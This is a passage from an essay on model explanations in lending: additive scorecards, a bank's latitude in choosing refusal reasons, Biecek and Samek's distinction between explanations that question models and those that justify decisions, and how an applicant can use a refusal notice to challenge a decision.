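The function gⱼ gives the points for factor j. The contribution of factor j compared with a reference b is gⱼ(xⱼ) − gⱼ(bⱼ), regardless of the order in which the factors change. There are no joint effects to divide, so Shapley values and occlusion agree. If the bank publishes the points and the passing score, an applicant can work out which changes would be enough to pass.

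A bank that uses a simple model still has some choice over the reasons it gives. If it lists only the top reasons, it must choose a reference point for ranking them. Several equally accurate scorecards may also give different reasons, so the bank could choose the one whose reasons look best. But it would then have to make its decisions with that scorecard, whereas with an opaque model it can change the explanation without changing any decisions.

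Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Explain to Question not to Justify*, reject the division of models into interpretable ones and black boxes. They point out that a linear model or decision tree can be hard to analyse even with 10 parameters, and that real ones often have hundreds or thousands of variables. They also warn that calling a model transparent can create the illusion that it is correct and unbiased. Both points are fair, but they are weak objections to a short scorecard, because its reader can at least see a bad rule, though she may need data to recognise it as bad.

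A simpler model may also be less accurate, and how much less depends on the task. A bank should try a scorecard before assuming it needs something more complex. This kind of model is much less promising for photographs and X-rays, because a single pixel means little by itself.

### To question or to justify

Biecek and Samek distinguish two cultures of research on explanations. One serves users such as patients and bank customers and is concerned with trust, law and ethics. The other serves developers and researchers, who use explanations to find faults in models and learn from the ones that work well. They think the second has received too little attention. They compare explanation methods to magnifying lenses that show different aspects of a model. They also argue that requiring user studies for every new method holds back advanced tools meant only for developers.

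This fits much of the evidence on ambiguity. Two conflicting explanations are a problem for someone who must justify a refusal, but they can give an engineer two things to test. A developer's tool doesn't need to persuade ordinary users, but it does need to be tested with developers, or at least to measurably improve a model, because experts can misread explanations too. Biecek and Samek accept that a method should provide a measurable benefit to the people it serves. Questioning a model doesn't guarantee finding its faults, since saliency maps failed to reveal a planted shortcut even to people warned that there might be one.

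Questioning models can't replace justifying decisions everywhere. Someone has to decide whether a questioned model is good enough to use, and a lender still has to give the applicant its reasons. Biecek and Samek's argument is more moderate than their title, since they ask for methods that question models in addition to those that justify decisions. They also describe the two cultures as extremes with many uses in between.

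The refusal notice is one of these. The bank writes it to account for a decision, but an applicant can use it to question that decision if the notice leads her to a wrong figure in her file or a rule she can challenge. To do this, she needs reasons specific enough to check and someone at the bank who can rerun the model with the corrected data.
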